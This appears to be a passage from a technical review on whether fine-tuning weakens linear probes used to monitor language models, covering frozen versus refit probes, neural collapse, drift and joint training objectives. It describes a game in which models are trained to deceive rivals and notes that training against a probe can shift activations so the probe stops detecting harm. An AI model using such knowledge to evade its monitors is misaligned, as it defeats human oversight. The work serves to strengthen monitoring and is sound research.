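Realignment uses no labels, so it is less exposed to shortcuts in them. But a ridge map amounts to predicting the old probe's scores, so it could partly reconstruct them from words that tend to appear in high-scoring prompts. A rotation has less freedom to do this because it has to match all of the activations at once, not just along the probe's direction.

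### When refitting creates the problem

Refitting can also make a property look lost when it is still there. Jayabahu (2026) demonstrated this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, which it must report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained probes to read the true bit from conversations with allies, then tested them on conversations with rivals.

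Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions about deceiving rivals and compared a probe refit for each instruction with a single probe trained under a reference instruction and then frozen. The weights were identical throughout, so training could not have removed any information.

| AUROC on conversations with rivals | Refit for each instruction | One frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| Range over 14 instructions | 0.080 to 1.000 | 0.875 to 1.000 |
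| Instruction with the largest gap | 0.080 | 0.986 |
| Median difference between instructions with similar deception rates | 0.335 | 0.025 |

Under two of the instructions, the model deceived rivals at almost the same rate, 80.3% and 80.5%, but the refit probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. The frozen probe could still read the bit at 0.986 under the second instruction, so the refit probe's low score does not mean that the instruction made the model hide the truth. Ordinary validation would not have exposed the refit probe's failure, because both probes were perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies under that instruction.

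This happens because the training labels were ambiguous. With an ally, the true bit always matches the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained on those conversations may learn to read either. With a rival, the two are opposites. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is +1 or −1 according to the true bit, and a second encodes the required answer in the same way. Conversations with allies produce (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which probes with weights (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1) both separate perfectly. Conversations with rivals produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which the first probe still ranks perfectly (AUROC 1) but the second ranks in exactly the wrong order (AUROC 0). Small changes in the activations could determine which of the two probes a refit finds.

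A score near zero shows that the probe ranks examples consistently but backwards. Reversing the probe that scored 0.080 would raise its score to 0.920. If the property had disappeared, the score would be near 0.5.

Training probes on both kinds of conversation resolves the ambiguity. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it answered falsely in every test conversation with a rival. At the final layer, probes trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006, while those trained on both kinds scored 1.000. The second group had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of clearer labels. Training on both kinds also requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have. Because the secret bit appears in the prompt, the successful probes may be detecting a stored copy of it rather than what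 the model believes.

The same problem could affect a monitor after fine-tuning. If a developer refits a probe on examples in which harmful prompts and refusals always occur together, the new probe may detect refusal rather than harmfulness. It would then miss the harmful prompts that the updated model no longer refuses, which are the most important ones to catch.

Comparing the two probes on the same test set can expose this kind of mistake. The best possible refit probe scores at least as well as the frozen one, so a refit that scores lower, as with 0.080 against 0.986, has a problem in its training data or fitting procedure. A refit score is therefore a lower bound on how readable the property is, apart from sampling error, and a better frozen or realigned score raises that bound. The refit probe can also be the better guide. When Jayabahu changed the game so that the model had to infer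 the bit by comparing two quantities, one frozen probe fell to 0.282 while refit probes reached 1.000, although the two scores came from different subsets of the conversations. Jayabahu recommends reporting both frozen and refit scores.

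## When does fine-tuning weaken the information itself?

Refitting a probe after fine-tuning does not always restore its original score. After reinforcement learning on code, for instance, even the refit probe scored lower than the original. Results like this are the best evidence for an intrinsic tradeoff, because they suggest that fine-tuning can weaken the information in the activations themselves, which no choice of probe could recover.

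Fine-tuning could weaken the information about a property in three ways. Training might continue long after the model has learned the task, until the activations contain little besides the answer. The task might require the model to treat alike inputs that the probe has to tell apart. Or the layer might lack the capacity to represent both the task and the property. If the cause is excessive training, the loss is not an intrinsic tradeoff, because the developer can stop sooner and keep both task accuracy and the information.

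### Training for too long

Developers of image classifiers often keep training after the network classifies every training example correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured what happens to the last layer during this period. They trained three types of network on seven image datasets, passing through each dataset 300 or 350 times. The activations of training images with the same label gathered around their class average, so the covariance of the activations within each class, Σ_W, approached zero. The class averages also moved to equal distances from one another. Papyan and colleagues call these changes neural collapse.

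Complete collapse would erase the information a probe needs to read anything other than the class label. Suppose a model learns to sort prompts into legal and medical ones, and both groups contain some harmful prompts. Once all legal prompts share one activation, no probe can pick out the harmful ones among them. The model was already sorting the training prompts perfectly before the collapse, so the collapse was not needed for training accuracy.

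Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy on new images kept improving during collapse, which would give developers a reason to keep training. By contrast, *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that in several settings, networks that had collapsed more on their training data did worse on tests, including tests of transfer to other tasks. The transfer result supports the idea that collapse destroys useful information, but it also suggests that accuracy does not depend on collapse. The paper also found that collapse on training images did not carry over to new ones. This matters for a monitor, which mostly reads new inputs.

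Activations never converge completely in a finite training run, and the remaining variation may be enough for a probe. Suppose that, within each class, a property sits at +2 or −2 along one coordinate, with a standard deviation of 1, so a probe has an AUROC of 0.998. If collapse shrinks all variation within the class a hundredfold, the property sits at ±0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a refit probe has the same AUROC. The property becomes hard to read only if the gap between its two values shrinks more than the variation around them. If the values shrank to ±0.02 but the standard deviation fell only to 0.1, the AUROC would drop to 0.611.

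Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, looked for this remaining variation using CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They merged the classes in pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a network on only the five merged labels. The activations collapsed into five clusters, as expected, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. They then labelled the images by smaller cluster and trained a linear probe on those labels. The probe identified the original classes of new images with more than 93% accuracy, about the same as a network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data. But airplanes and dogs look very different, so a network may preserve this distinction more easily than the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts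 on the same subject.

Ordinary fine-tuning may not reach collapse. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for it in four standard fine-tuning tasks, including two in which BERT learned to detect toxic comments or to judge how two sentences relate. Collapse either did not occur or would have needed more training than usual. They had expected to find it because it would have explained why retraining only the last layer makes a network more accurate on under-represented groups.

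Language models also have to predict the next token, which is a much more detailed task than choosing among a few labels. If "walked" follows one context and "ran" follows another, the model needs different activations for the two contexts, even though both words are past-tense verbs. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) turns this into a limit on collapse. The variation in activations within a category of tokens must be at least proportional to the information the context gives about which of those tokens comes next. Abrahao proves this for binary categories and leaves the general case as a conjecture.

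Measurements on 14 pretrained models fit the theory. In 13 of them, differences between contexts with the same next token made up 79% to 91% of the variance near the last layer, while differences between ten broad categories of tokens made up only 4% to 12%. In a fully collapsed network, differences between categories would make up all of the variance. But the theorem guarantees only that the variation needed to choose the next token is preserved, and a model that has learned to answer only "yes" or "no" needs much less of it.

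### When the task conflicts with the probe

A developer might train a model to comply with every request, harmful or not, and rely on a probe to flag the harmful ones. This training rewards the model for ignoring the difference between harmful and harmless requests, which the probe has to detect.

At the last layer, such a conflict can create an intrinsic tradeoff. The output head multiplies the activation h by a matrix W to give every token a score. If W has full column rank, Wh₁ = Wh₂ implies h₁ = h₂, so two inputs with identical scores must have identical activations. Fine-tuning a model to give harmful and harmless prompts exactly equal scores would therefore remove the distinction between them from the last layer at that position. High accuracy requires only that the right token score highest, so the activations can still differ. The distinction can also remain in earlier layers or at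 earlier tokens.

A model can also learn to ignore a property without erasing it. Suppose one layer encodes harmful prompts as +s and harmless ones as −s, and the next layer multiplies this number by c, giving cs or −cs. If the task requires 0 for both, training can reduce the error by shrinking c, s or both. Under gradient descent on the loss ½c²s² with very small steps, c² and s² fall by equal amounts until one of them reaches zero.

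If training starts from s = 2 and c = 1, c falls to 0 but s falls only to √3 (about 1.73), so the model ignores the property but a probe can still read it. If training starts from s = 1 and c = 2, s falls to 0 and the property disappears. A direct conflict can therefore erase a property, but in this example the outcome depends on the initial weights.

In practice, properties often survive such conflicts. Yang and colleagues trained a network to give airplanes and dogs the same answer, yet a probe could still tell the two apart. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, harmful and harmless completions stayed separable even when training targeted the probe itself. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning suppresses behavior quickly while representations drift slowly.

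Some losses affect only part of the model. *Represented but misread* (2026) trained separate probes for the authorship of a text on the base and post-trained versions of six model families. At the tokens of the text, the probes performed about as well after post-training as before. At the last position before the answer, in the upper third of the network, they performed worse in four of the six families on at least one set of texts. Drift alone doesn't explain this loss, because each version of the model had its own probe. But a developer who sees such a loss should probe other positions and layers before concluding that the model has lost the information.

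### Collapse and drift in the same study

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto produced both real loss and drift in small language models. The study began with a problem in a method for explaining activations in words. One model generates an explanation of an activation, and a second reconstructs the activation from that text. The explanation passes if the reconstruction is close to the original. Dingeto tested a published system of this kind for Qwen2.5-7B. Its reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), but only about 2% of the specific claims in its explanations noticeably lowered the score when changed. An explanation could therefore pass even if most of its details were wrong.

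Dingeto then trained eight-layer models on 120,000 synthetic stories. Each story mentions a person, a place and an object before the point where Dingeto read the activation, so Dingeto knew the correct answers for a probe exactly.

The collapse came from training the model to make its activations resemble their reconstructions, which was meant to improve the explanations. At every strength tested, this removed details of the story from the activations. Freshly trained probes also lost accuracy, although the model predicted text as well as before. To see why, suppose that the first coordinate of an activation holds the topic and the second holds the object, but the explanation conveys only the topic. The activation (2, 1) becomes (2, 0) when rebuilt, so training pulls the original towards (2, 0) and weakens the information about the object. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such objective. The experiment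 shows that a model can lose readable information while keeping its accuracy, but not how often this happens.

Continued training alone caused the drift. An affine map restored the frozen probes, so the information was still there.

Dingeto's remedy is RECAP, short for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors. It adds small linear classifiers, or heads, that read a chosen layer while the model trains. The model and heads together minimise

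L = L_text + w·L_heads(h, y),

where L_text is the usual loss for predicting text, y is the content that the heads must read from the activation h, and w sets how much the heads matter. This prevents the collapse because y comes from the text and not from the model's own reconstruction, so discarding the content raises the loss. The heads also learn alongside the model and so do not go out of date. Because the model could adapt to its own heads, Dingeto tested the result with independently trained probes. In all five runs on the synthetic stories, they read the chosen details perfectly. The prediction loss rose by 0.001 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of loss, which is equivalent to 0.1% higher perplexity.

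Dingeto also applied RECAP to Pythia-160M, a pretrained model, so that probes could detect which of 64 common words had appeared in the last 64 tokens. The improvement did not last after the heads were removed. The table shows the AUROC of probes refit at each step of ordinary fine-tuning, averaged separately over two groups of words.

| Steps without heads | Model trained with RECAP | Comparison model |
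|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.983 and 0.992 | 0.768 and 0.796 |
| 250 | 0.827 and 0.849 | 0.769 and 0.795 |
| 1,000 | 0.806 and 0.823 | 0.771 and 0.795 |
| 2,000 | 0.789 and 0.812 | 0.770 and 0.793 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made these words much harder to read even for a refit probe, so the information itself had weakened. Fine-tuning on fresh text from the original training distribution had the same effect, so a change of subject matter was not the cause. But the scores fell only towards those of the comparison model, which had trained without the heads and whose scores hardly changed over the same 2,000 steps. Fine-tuning seems to have removed the extra readability that RECAP had added and left what the model would have had without RECAP. The comparison model is therefore the better guide for a probe on an ordinary pretrained model. These results come from single runs on a small model and cover only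 one kind of property.

Applying the heads at every tenth step kept the AUROCs at 0.849 and 0.900. RECAP's benefits are also narrow. Probes for words outside the chosen set did no better than on the comparison model, and replacing the activation at the layer in question barely changed the model's behavior. So a probe can easily read content that has little influence on what the model does.

### How much room a property needs

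A layer with too few dimensions can't encode a task and an unrelated property independently. For example, three classes at the corners of an equilateral triangle use both dimensions of a two-dimensional layer, so any movement that encodes another property also changes the distances to the classes. With a third dimension, the layer could encode that property separately. In general, the averages of C classes span at most C − 1 dimensions, so a ten-class task needs only nine of the 4,096 dimensions in a typical activation.

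A language model's output head scores many thousands of tokens and may use every dimension to some extent, so there may be no direction it leaves completely unused. But a probe can detect a binary property that accounts for very little of the variance. For example, if each of 4,096 coordinates has variance 1 and a property adds +2 or −2 to one of them, a probe has an AUROC of 0.998, even though the property accounts for only about 0.1% of the total variance.

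Dingeto's experiments on Pythia-160M, whose activations have 768 dimensions, roughly show when space becomes scarce. The balanced version of the loss gives more weight to the rare cases where a word is present.

| Words the heads must detect | Loss for the heads | Weight w | Added prediction loss (nats) | AUROC of fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | Plain | 1.0 | 0.047 | 1.000 |
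| 64 | Plain | 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 | Balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | Balanced | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

With 64 words and the balanced loss, the 95% interval for the change in language-modeling loss runs from −0.015 to +0.034 nats, so the change may be zero. With 512 words, perplexity rose by 15% to 22%. This rise may reflect limited capacity, but the 512-word runs also gave the heads ten times as much weight, which could have raised perplexity by itself. Newly trained probes could still read all 512 words.

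Preserving so many words required the balanced loss. Under the plain loss, the heads could score well by always predicting that a rare word was absent, and newly trained probes could not read the words. A failure to preserve many properties at once can therefore come from a badly chosen objective rather than a lack of space.

If a layer has too little room for all its information, making some content easier to read should make other content harder to read. This happened in the story models, whose activations have only 256 dimensions. When Dingeto chose only some of the details to make easier to read, the readability of the others fell from 0.21–0.27 to 0.10–0.15. It did not happen in any of the eight RECAP runs on Pythia-160M. Lack of room is therefore a plausible problem when a small layer holds hundreds of properties, but it is unlikely to explain why a large model loses a single harmful-intent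 probe.

### When the labels change with the model

Some probes predict something about the model's own behavior, such as whether its answer is correct. Fine-tuning changes the model's answers, so it may get a question right that it previously got wrong. The probe's scores before and after fine-tuning are then measured against different labels, even if the questions are the same. Labels for whether a prompt is harmful don't have this problem because they don't depend on the model.

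Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, studied probes of this kind. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-3B to answer factual questions, using LoRA and two of its variants, DoRA and PiSSA. The models had to answer NQ-Open and TriviaQA questions from memory, but could find the answers to SQuAD questions in a passage. GPT-5-mini compared each answer with reference answers and labelled it correct or incorrect. The researchers then trained a new linear probe on each model to predict these labels, and chose the best layer using separate validation questions.

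| Dataset | Accuracy gain (percentage points) | Model | Probe AUROC before | Probe AUROC after, three methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.4–3.1 | Llama | 0.753 | 0.706–0.744 |
| | | Mistral | 0.775 | 0.723–0.728 |
| | | Qwen | 0.760 | 0.727–0.752 |
| TriviaQA | 2.6–6.1 | Llama | 0.809 | 0.850–0.864 |
| | | Mistral | 0.867 | 0.867–0.868 |
| | | Qwen | 0.856 | 0.865–0.868 |
| SQuAD | 0.1–1.6 | Llama | 0.710 | 0.717–0.779 |
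| | | Mistral | 0.781 | 0.745–0.760 |
| | | Qwen | 0.736 | 0.737–0.746 |

Accuracy rose in every case, but the probes got worse in all nine NQ-Open comparisons. They improved in all nine TriviaQA comparisons and in six of the nine for SQuAD. Some changes are tiny, such as Mistral's gain of at most 0.0011 on TriviaQA, and the SQuAD results are noisy because fewer than one answer in ten was wrong. Still, the NQ-Open results look like a tradeoff in which the models became more accurate but their errors became harder for a linear probe to detect.

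Changing labels could produce this pattern even if the probe remained just as good at detecting each remaining error. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. Twenty of the errors are easy to detect, and the probe scores each of them above every correct answer. The other 20 are hard to detect, and the probe scores them above a random correct answer only 60% of the time. The AUROC is the average over the two groups,

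(20 × 1 + 20 × 0.6) / 40 = 0.80.

Fine-tuning then corrects the 20 easy errors, and their scores become like those of the other correct answers. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but the AUROC falls to 0.60 because only the hard errors remain. The probe detects these as well as it did before. If fine-tuning had corrected the hard errors instead, the AUROC would have risen to 1. This effect could contribute to both the declines on NQ-Open and the gains on TriviaQA.

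The effect is probably smaller in Hu and colleagues' experiments, because accuracy rose by only a few points. Suppose half of a model's answers were wrong at first, the AUROC was 0.75, and fine-tuning corrected three errors in every 100 answers. Even if the probe had detected all three perfectly, the AUROC would fall by only 0.016, to (50 × 0.75 − 3) / 47 = 0.734. The largest decline on NQ-Open was 0.052. The effect could explain a decline that large only if far more answers had changed, with new errors offsetting most of the corrections.

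Results from other error detectors also suggest that changed labels are not the whole explanation. Hu and colleagues tested several detectors that use only the model's outputs. On NQ-Open, the AUROC of a detector based on the probability of the model's answer rose by an average of 0.07 to 0.11 after fine-tuning, depending on the model. This detector was evaluated on the same new labels as the probes, so the remaining errors were not harder for every method to detect. But the researchers link the improvement in several output-based detectors to the fine-tuned models' more uniform answers, which may have outweighed any increase in difficulty.

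The test questions also changed, because Hu and colleagues discarded refusals. The original Llama model refused 106 of the 1,805 NQ-Open questions, while the LoRA version refused three. The fine-tuned model's probe was therefore tested on about 100 questions that were missing from the original model's test. If the original model tended to refuse questions that were hard for it, these extra questions may have lowered the fine-tuned model's probe score.

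A fairer comparison would also test both probes on only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. In the 100-question example, this would leave the 60 original correct answers and the 20 hard errors, and the AUROC would be 0.60 before and after fine-tuning. A drop in AUROC on these questions would be better evidence that the activations had lost information about correctness.

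## Can a model lose the task and keep the probe?

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at a task while a probe can still read the information needed for that task. Two studies from November 2026 found this, one using an artificial grammar and the other using questions about who wrote a text. Both measured the model's behavior separately from what its activations contain. In the second study, the probe's result also depended on which token it read.

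### Behavior changes first

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* trains small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar. Each sequence starts as one symbol. In each of four rounds, rules replace every symbol with a pair of symbols, so the final sequence has 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol has six alternative rules, so A might become "BC" or "DE", much as different phrases can express the same idea.

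After pretraining, the researchers deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only the other three. If they deleted the rule that turns A into "DE", the model should stop writing "DE", but nothing in the new data requires it to forget that "DE" stands for A.

The rate at which the model's own sequences used deleted rules fell quickly from one half to almost zero. To measure the representation, a new linear probe was trained at each checkpoint to identify a symbol. Its training sequences used only the remaining rules, and it was tested on symbols written with deleted ones. The probe could succeed only if the model still represented "DE" in the same way as A's other forms. It kept working long after the model had stopped using deleted rules, and its accuracy fell only after orders of magnitude more training.

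The model could also still use the deleted rules as context. When those rules appeared earlier in a sequence, it predicted the last token almost as well as possible until the representation began to deteriorate.

### Why the representation lasts longer

The researchers explain the delay by how the weights move. Their optimizer, Adam, makes updates of roughly the same size, set by the learning rate η. If the updates keep pointing in one direction, a weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If they point in random directions, they partly cancel, and it moves only about η√t. The time needed to travel a distance D is therefore

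t = D/η for steady movement, and t = (D/η)² for random movement.

Halving the learning rate should double the time a change takes if the training data push steadily toward it, and quadruple the time if the change comes from random noise in the updates. In runs at three learning rates, the change in behavior followed the first pattern and the loss of the representation followed the second. This suggests that the training data steadily push the model to stop using deleted rules, while noise slowly erodes its ability to recognize them. If so, a lower learning rate would leave the representation more intact by the time the behavior has changed.

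A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers changed the loss so that it no longer lowered the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The use of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the probe's accuracy fell just as before. Continued suppression of the behavior therefore did not cause the damage to the representation.

A strong enough pull towards the original weights prevented the damage. The probe's accuracy stayed close to 1 throughout the run, and the model stopped using deleted rules just as quickly as without the pull. Strong enough weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, made the representation deteriorate sooner.

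### Evidence from natural language

The researchers repeated the experiment with a 34-million-parameter model trained on English and French. When they fine-tuned it on English alone, it stopped producing French well before step 100. To test whether it still processed French, they compared its activations for ordinary French sentences with its activations for the same sentences with most of the words shuffled. The two sets of activations became more alike only after about step 100, which suggests that the model was becoming less sensitive to what made the sentences coherent.

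A relearning test was consistent with this. When the researchers reintroduced French after 100 steps, the model recovered almost immediately, but after 1,000 steps it needed much more training. An English–Turkish model gave similar results.

But the delay was short, since the representation had begun to deteriorate by about step 100 of a 100,000-step run. The researchers used similarity between activations here instead of a probe, and fine-tuned each model only once per language. They then trained two larger models, Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B and 1.5B, to use only certain code formats, and saw a similar delay "in limited cases". The experiments show that behavior can change before the representation does, but not how long a probe on a large model would keep working.

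The lost behavior was also one that the fine-tuning data discouraged. The second study shows that a model can get worse at a task even when the fine-tuning data doesn't discourage it.

### Worse answers from readable text

*Represented but misread* compares six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. The models had to judge whether German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries were written by a human or an AI. The study scores both the answers and the probes by d′, the separation d from earlier. A d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and a negative value means the ranking is backwards. Many models gave nearly every text the same answer, so the study calculates d′ for the answers from the relative probabilities the models assigned to "human" and "AI".

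Post-training lowered the answers' d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons, by an average of 0.34 across the six model families (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). The largest models also declined. Gemma 3 12B fell from 1.64 to 0.68 on the textbook summaries, equivalent to a drop in AUROC from 0.88 to 0.68. However, many base models were already close to guessing, so they had little ability to lose.

The probes did far better than the answers, with a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper articles and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. These scores do not require a deep representation of authorship, since a classifier given only word frequencies reached 1.73 on the chats, higher than the median probe.

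### The verdict depends on the token

The study also trained probes on one version of a model and tested them on the other. Probes that read the text's own tokens lost at most 0.15 d′ on average at any depth, while those that read the last token of the prompt lost 0.7 to 1.9 d′ on average in the upper third of the network.

The declines described earlier in four of the six families show that retraining did not always remove the difference. The largest decline was 0.90, for Gemma 3 4B on the textbook summaries. Apertus did worse on the chats but better on the newspaper articles, and OLMo 2 did not decline.

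The results at the text tokens may look better than they would in deployment, for two reasons. First, most probes on the newspaper articles and textbook summaries already had the highest measurable score, which could hide small losses. On the chats, where losses had more room to show, the largest was still only 0.16. Second, the study rescaled each model's activations separately before applying the probe, which removes simple shifts that could make a frozen probe's alarms unreliable.

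Probe results can differ between a text token and the last token because language models process text from left to right. A text token can't use a question that comes after it, but the information needed for the answer has to reach the last token from the earlier ones. Suppose a text token encodes authorship as +2 or −2, and the last token receives a copy of this signal plus unrelated noise with variance 1. A probe at the last token then has an AUROC of 0.998. If fine-tuning reduces the copy to a quarter of its strength, the AUROC falls to 0.760, even though nothing has changed at the text token.

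The study used versions of Apertus and OLMo 2 from before and after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training. To locate the change inside each model, it replaced activations in one version with the other version's activations for the same prompt. The table shows the d′ of Apertus's answers on the textbook summaries after a replacement at layer 16 of 32.

| Version of Apertus | No replacement | Text tokens replaced | Tokens after the text replaced |
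|---|---|---|---|
| Base, given fine-tuned activations | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| Fine-tuned, given base activations | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |

Replacing the text tokens' activations made little difference, but replacing those after the text transferred the whole change in performance. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. Below layer 14 in Apertus, however, replacing the text tokens' activations transferred part of the change, so a probe that still works there does not prove that those activations are functionally unchanged. The method is also imperfect, since the base model with fine-tuned activations did much worse (−0.42) than the fine-tuned model (−0.04).

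Duan found more damage than Shire and Kim, perhaps partly because the two studies read different tokens. Duan read the last token of the prompt, while Shire and Kim averaged over the user's message in their main tests of instruction-tuned models. But the studies also used different updates and layers.

A probe on the user's text may therefore keep working after one at the end of the prompt fails, at least for properties of the text. It can't replace a probe for the model's intended answer, because that answer may not be available until the model has read the whole request.

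### Testing several training signals

*Represented but misread* also reports a controlled experiment in fine-tuning OLMo 2 7B with LoRA. Every run used 20,000 ordinary conversations, and some added about 2,000 news articles with questions about authorship. The authorship labels were correct, random, or based on the stereotype that formal writing comes from an AI. "Probe loss" in the table is the d′ lost by moving a probe between the base and fine-tuned models, measured at the last token in the upper third of the network.

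| Added labels | Answers, newspaper articles | Probe loss, newspaper articles | Answers, textbook summaries | Probe loss, textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.06 | 0.22 | −0.12 | 0.25 |
| Stereotyped | −0.35 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Random | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Correct | 2.18 | 2.09 | 1.39 | 1.19 |

The correct labels improved the answers most and damaged the transferred probes most, but this doesn't establish a tradeoff, because random labels also did substantial damage with almost no improvement in the answers. The damage was mostly drift. On the newspaper articles, new probes at about two-thirds of the network's depth scored between 2.93 and 3.14 after fine-tuning, compared with 3.14 before it. At the text tokens, transferred probes lost at most 0.02 in nearly every case.

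The same training made the model worse on the chats. Its answers fell from 0.04 with no added labels to −0.58 with the correct news labels, because the model had learned to rely on features that mark AI-written news but suggest the wrong author in chat messages. A new probe could still detect who wrote the chats with a d′ of 1.32, close to the base model's 1.42.

### Readable information is not always used

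A probe can succeed where the model fails because it is a separate classifier, and it can detect information that the model doesn't use or uses incorrectly. For example, a probe on the base version of Apertus perfectly separated true statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" from false ones, while the model's own answers tended to rank the false statements above the true ones (AUROC 0.27). After post-training, the model's answers were almost perfect and the probe's score was unchanged.

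One can test whether a model uses a property by removing the property and seeing whether the model's performance changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed such a test in *Amnesic Probing*. They train a linear classifier to predict the property, then delete the directions the classifier relies on from the activations. If the property lies along the first of two coordinates, this turns (2, 1) into (0, 1). They repeat this until a new linear classifier does little better than always guessing the most common label, then pass the altered activations to the rest of the model.

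Deleting directions can harm a model even if it never used the property. The researchers therefore also deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows their results for BERT's last layer as accuracies in percent. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe | Most common label | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
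|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

BERT relied heavily on parts of speech to predict words. Deleting information about phrase boundaries did not hurt its predictions, even though a probe could identify those boundaries well. Across all six properties tested, the probe's accuracy had no detectable relation to how much deleting a property hurt word prediction.

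Deleting a property can also remove others that correlate with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its final step. This restored word prediction after they deleted parts of speech, but not after they deleted grammatical relations between words, so deleting those relations had also removed something else.

A negative result applies only to the task and layer tested. The words in the table were visible to BERT, which may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. When the researchers hid the words, deleting phrase boundaries lowered accuracy from 57.7% to between 56.2% and 56.9%, slightly more than deleting random directions did.

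A developer could run this test before and after fine-tuning. Suppose that before fine-tuning, deleting the harmful-intent directions lowers a model's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90% to 40%. After fine-tuning, the model refuses 20% of these prompts with or without the deletion, but a harmful-intent probe still has an AUROC of 0.99. The probe remains useful as a monitor because it can flag harmful prompts whether or not the model refuses them. But its high AUROC would not be evidence that the model still acts on the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

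### Independent movement is not joint preservation

A model's behavior and its readability to a probe can each change without the other, but this does not prove that a developer can always preserve both. Suppose fine-tuning could produce a model with 95% task accuracy and a probe AUROC of 0.6, or one with 60% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.95, but never one that scored well on both. Either measure could still fall while the other stayed the same, but the developer could not avoid the tradeoff by fine-tuning differently.

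Ruling this out requires a model that does well on both task accuracy and probe preservation. OLMo 2 did so when trained with the correct labels. It learned to judge newspaper articles, and a new probe still worked, but that probe measured the same property that the training rewarded. The grammar model with a pull towards its original weights is a harder case, because it learned to avoid the deleted rules and still represented them, even though they never appeared in its fine-tuning data. However, that model had only 12.6 million parameters and learned an artificial language, so it is weak evidence about a safety probe on a large model.

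## Can a model be trained to keep both, and what does it cost?

Ordinary fine-tuning optimizes only the task, so whatever happens to the probe is a side effect. A developer who wants to keep both task accuracy and a working probe can add the probe to the training objective. The closest experiments so far suggest that this reduces task accuracy only slightly or not at all. But most of them measured how often the model gives harmful answers rather than how well a probe works, and the ones that measured probes mainly trained the model to lower a probe's score.

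### A loss with three terms

The simplest joint objective adds two penalties to the task loss:

L = L_task + λ·L_probe + β·L_KL.

L_task is the usual loss on the fine-tuning data, L_probe measures damage to the probe, and L_KL is the KL anchor. The weights λ and β set the strength of the penalties, and setting both to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning.

The right L_probe depends on what the developer wants to preserve. A developer who wants to keep a frozen probe's alarms can use the squared change in the probe's score, (z′ − z)², averaged over stored prompts. One who wants to keep the property readable can use the classification error of a probe that learns alongside the model, as in Dingeto's RECAP. The KL anchor alone can't protect a frozen probe, as the rotation argument showed.

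Some researchers instead train a model against a probe, using the probe's harmfulness score as a penalty. They want the model to become less harmful, but training can also lower the penalty by shifting the activations so that the probe no longer detects harm.

Choosing the weights can be difficult. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a weighted sum of a task loss and a safety loss. A fairly wide range of weights worked well for writing code, but only a narrow range did for mathematics. For some pairs of tasks, the good ranges barely overlapped. A developer would probably have to tune λ separately for each task too.

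### When the gradients conflict

Training moves the weights in small steps, each one against the gradient of the loss. Let g_t be the gradient of the task loss, g_p the gradient of the probe loss, and φ the angle between them. If cos φ is negative, a step that improves the task damages the probe. The developer can avoid this by removing the conflicting part of the task gradient:

g′ = g_t − (g_t·g_p / |g_p|²) g_p.

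*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses this formula with the gradient of a safety loss in place of g_p. If the two gradients don't conflict, the method leaves the task gradient unchanged.

The immediate cost is easy to calculate. A small step of size η along the original gradient lowers the task loss by about η|g_t|². A step along g′ lowers it by

η(g_t·g′) = η|g_t|²(1 − cos²φ),

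so the correction removes a fraction cos²φ of the progress. That is 1% when the cosine is −0.1 and 25% when it is −0.5. For example, if g_p is (1, 0) and g_t is (−1, 1.73), the cosine is −0.5. The corrected gradient is (0, 1.73), and the progress falls from 4η to 3η.

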